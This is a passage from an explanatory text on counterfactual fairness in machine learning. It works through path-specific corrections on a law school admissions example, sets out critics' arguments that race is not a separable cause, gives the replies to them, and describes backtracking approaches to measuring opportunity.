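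Silvia Chiappa's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2019) requires each person's decision to be the same as it would have been if A had been different along the unfair paths only. Her method uses the person's recovered noise to correct the features on those paths, so the predictor does not have to discard those features.

The worked example has five possible versions of the applicant, depending on which effects the school considers unfair. The last column gives the output of the attribute-blind predictor, 0.5G + 0.05L:

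| Effects of A removed | Grade average | Test score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 33.0 | 3.20 |
| Direct effect on the test score | 3.1 | 36.0 | 3.35 |
| All effects on the test score, but not the effect on grades | 3.1 | 39.2 | 3.51 |
| Effect on grades and its consequences for the test score | 3.5 | 36.2 | 3.56 |
| All | 3.5 | 39.2 | 3.71 |

With a cut-off of 3.5, an auditor would find that A changed the decision under the last three definitions of unfairness but not under the second. The noise values are the same in every row, so recovering them more accurately would not settle the disagreement.

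Path-specific answers also need stronger assumptions. The third row uses a grade average of 3.5 to calculate the test score but gives the predictor a grade average of 3.1, and no experiment could give one applicant both. Hidden causes can change the split between paths. Under the equations from the earlier correlated-noise example, the second row's test score would be 37.6. Kusner and colleagues warn that even when only some paths are unfair, the necessary correction may not be identifiable from the data without assumptions about the form of the equations.

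An analyst who decides that a path is unfair must still decide how large a correction to make. In the statistics blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML*, Jessica quotes an example by the philosopher Lily Hu. Jamal is a Black student with a grade average of 3.7. His white counterpart, Greg, might have 3.7 at the same school, 3.9 after an adjustment for the racial gap at that school, or 3.82 at a mostly white school nearby after an adjustment for the national gap. In an additive-noise model, Jamal's residual depends on whether the analyst compares him with Black students at his school or across the country.

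### The objection that race is not a separable cause

For Hu and other critics, the trouble with Greg goes deeper than the choice of correction. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, criticises the common idea that racial discrimination is the effect of changing race while the person stays otherwise the same. She does not rest her case on the practical impossibility of changing anyone's race. Her argument has roughly these steps:

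1. Racial categories are products of history, created by practices such as slavery, segregation and immigration law, and not by biology.
2. Race is therefore a system of social relations and meanings, and skin colour is only a sign of a person's place in it.
3. That place shapes a person's medical care, neighbourhood and schooling from before birth.
4. So nobody can specify a change in race that leaves the rest of the person intact.

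She compares the task to measuring the effect of being Germany rather than Uruguay. Once the analyst treats each country's history, language and institutions as separate factors, nothing recognisable as "Germanness" remains.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make a similar argument against causal graphs. Interventions assume modularity, meaning that changing one equation leaves the others unchanged. In the Berkeley admissions data mentioned earlier, for example, an analyst isolates the direct effect of sex by imagining everyone applying to mathematics and then changing only the sex on the form. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. An analyst who removes them one at a time is no longer studying the category that makes sex discrimination wrong.

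In the worked example's equation for grades, −0.4 stands for the effect of A and 0.3 for the applicant's own noise. On this view, if segregated schools and low expectations are part of what it means to have A = 1, an analyst cannot subtract them as an effect to reveal an applicant untouched by race. The applicant may also have earned the extra 0.3 by learning to cope with those conditions.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, conclude that social categories usually cannot be manipulated in the way counterfactuals require. They also stress that someone has to choose which alternative versions of a person count as similar enough, and that different choices can give contradictory verdicts. They want analysts to state such choices and value judgements openly, but do not reject all uses of counterfactuals.

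### What the replies answer

The definition of counterfactual fairness holds fixed only what A does not affect, so the applicant's grades and test score change along with A. Kasirzadeh and Smart misdescribe the method in part of their criticism, where they write that it changes race and supposes that everything else about the person stays the same.

Alvarez and Ruggieri make this point in reply to the critics. Where ordinary situation testing changes A and holds all else equal, they prefer to change A and everything that depends on it, because they, too, regard protected attributes as social constructs. They call this "fairness given the difference", a phrase they credit to Kohler-Hausmann.

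Their reply refutes the claim that the method ignores the social consequences of race, but it does not answer the argument about modularity. Changing the features that depend on A still assumes that A is separate from them, that the equations would still hold after the change, and that the applicant would keep the same noise. Hu's example already allows Greg's grades to differ from Jamal's, and the argument still applies. Alvarez and Ruggieri partly concede this when they describe the causal model as an agreed view of the problem, with no ground truth behind it.

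In one of their two defenses of treating race and sex as causes, Kusner and colleagues cite experiments that put different names on otherwise identical job applications. They interpret these experiments as changing one aspect of race, which is how employers perceive it. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that such studies can provide evidence of discrimination, but she thinks they are persuasive because most people believe that applicants with equal credentials deserve equal treatment, not because the studies isolate the effect of race.

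Either way, the experiments give little support to noise recovery. Changing the name on an application leaves the grades on it unchanged, so the experimenter doesn't need to recover anyone's noise. The results concern how perceived race affects an employer's decision, so they are not evidence that changing an applicant's race would raise their grades by 0.4.

Their other defence, which is more useful here, is to treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many specific interventions, each of which may be feasible even if all of them together are not. An analyst can then specify which interventions are meant. Suppose equal school funding would raise the applicant's grade average by 0.15, and equal funding, housing and treatment by teachers would together raise it by 0.4. The counterfactual average is 3.25 in the first case and 3.5 in the second. Each answer has a clear meaning, and evidence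 from real policy changes could bear on it. But a regression on A estimates only the total gap, so subtraction gives the right counterfactual only for a set of changes that would close the whole gap.

The critics therefore have a strong case against treating a residual as the part of a person unaffected by race. But the 0.3 still measures how far the applicant's grades exceed the average for people with A = 1, and a school could decide to reward that difference without claiming to know what the applicant would have achieved under another race. The school would then have to defend its rule on moral grounds. Kohler-Hausmann argues that any finding of discrimination needs a moral defence anyway, and an account of what the racial category consists of.

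### Keeping race fixed

Backtracking offers a way to use a causal model without changing anyone's race. Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, hold the protected attribute fixed and ask what else would have had to differ for the person to get another outcome. Because they replace no equation, they do not need to assume modularity. (Joshua Loftus was also one of the researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness.)

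In their main example, an employer makes an offer to everyone in the majority group and to minority members whose qualification score is above zero. Scores in both groups are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. To measure opportunity, the analyst holds each person's group fixed, redraws the score and keeps only the draws that lead to an offer. The average score in those draws is 0 for the majority and 0.80 for the minority. One of their criteria, equality of counterfactual opportunity between groups, requires the whole distribution of these scores to be the same for both groups.

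Noise terms can also be used to measure the effort needed to get a different outcome, as Fang and colleagues do for loans. In the law school example, each extra point of grade noise raises the attribute-blind prediction by 0.9. An average applicant with A = 1 has a prediction of 2.87 and would need 0.70 more grade points to reach a cut-off of 3.5. An average applicant with A = 0 has a prediction of 3.38 and would need 0.13 more. The school can measure this disparity without supposing that anyone's race had been different.

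The approach cannot tell a rejected applicant whether they would have got in if A had been 0, because it compares what different people would need. The analyst also has to decide which noise terms a person could realistically change, since working harder might raise someone's grades but nobody can choose to have a lucky test day. Bynum and colleagues acknowledge that qualifications may measure access to resources as well as merit, so an employer who applied the same threshold to everyone could still be rewarding privilege.
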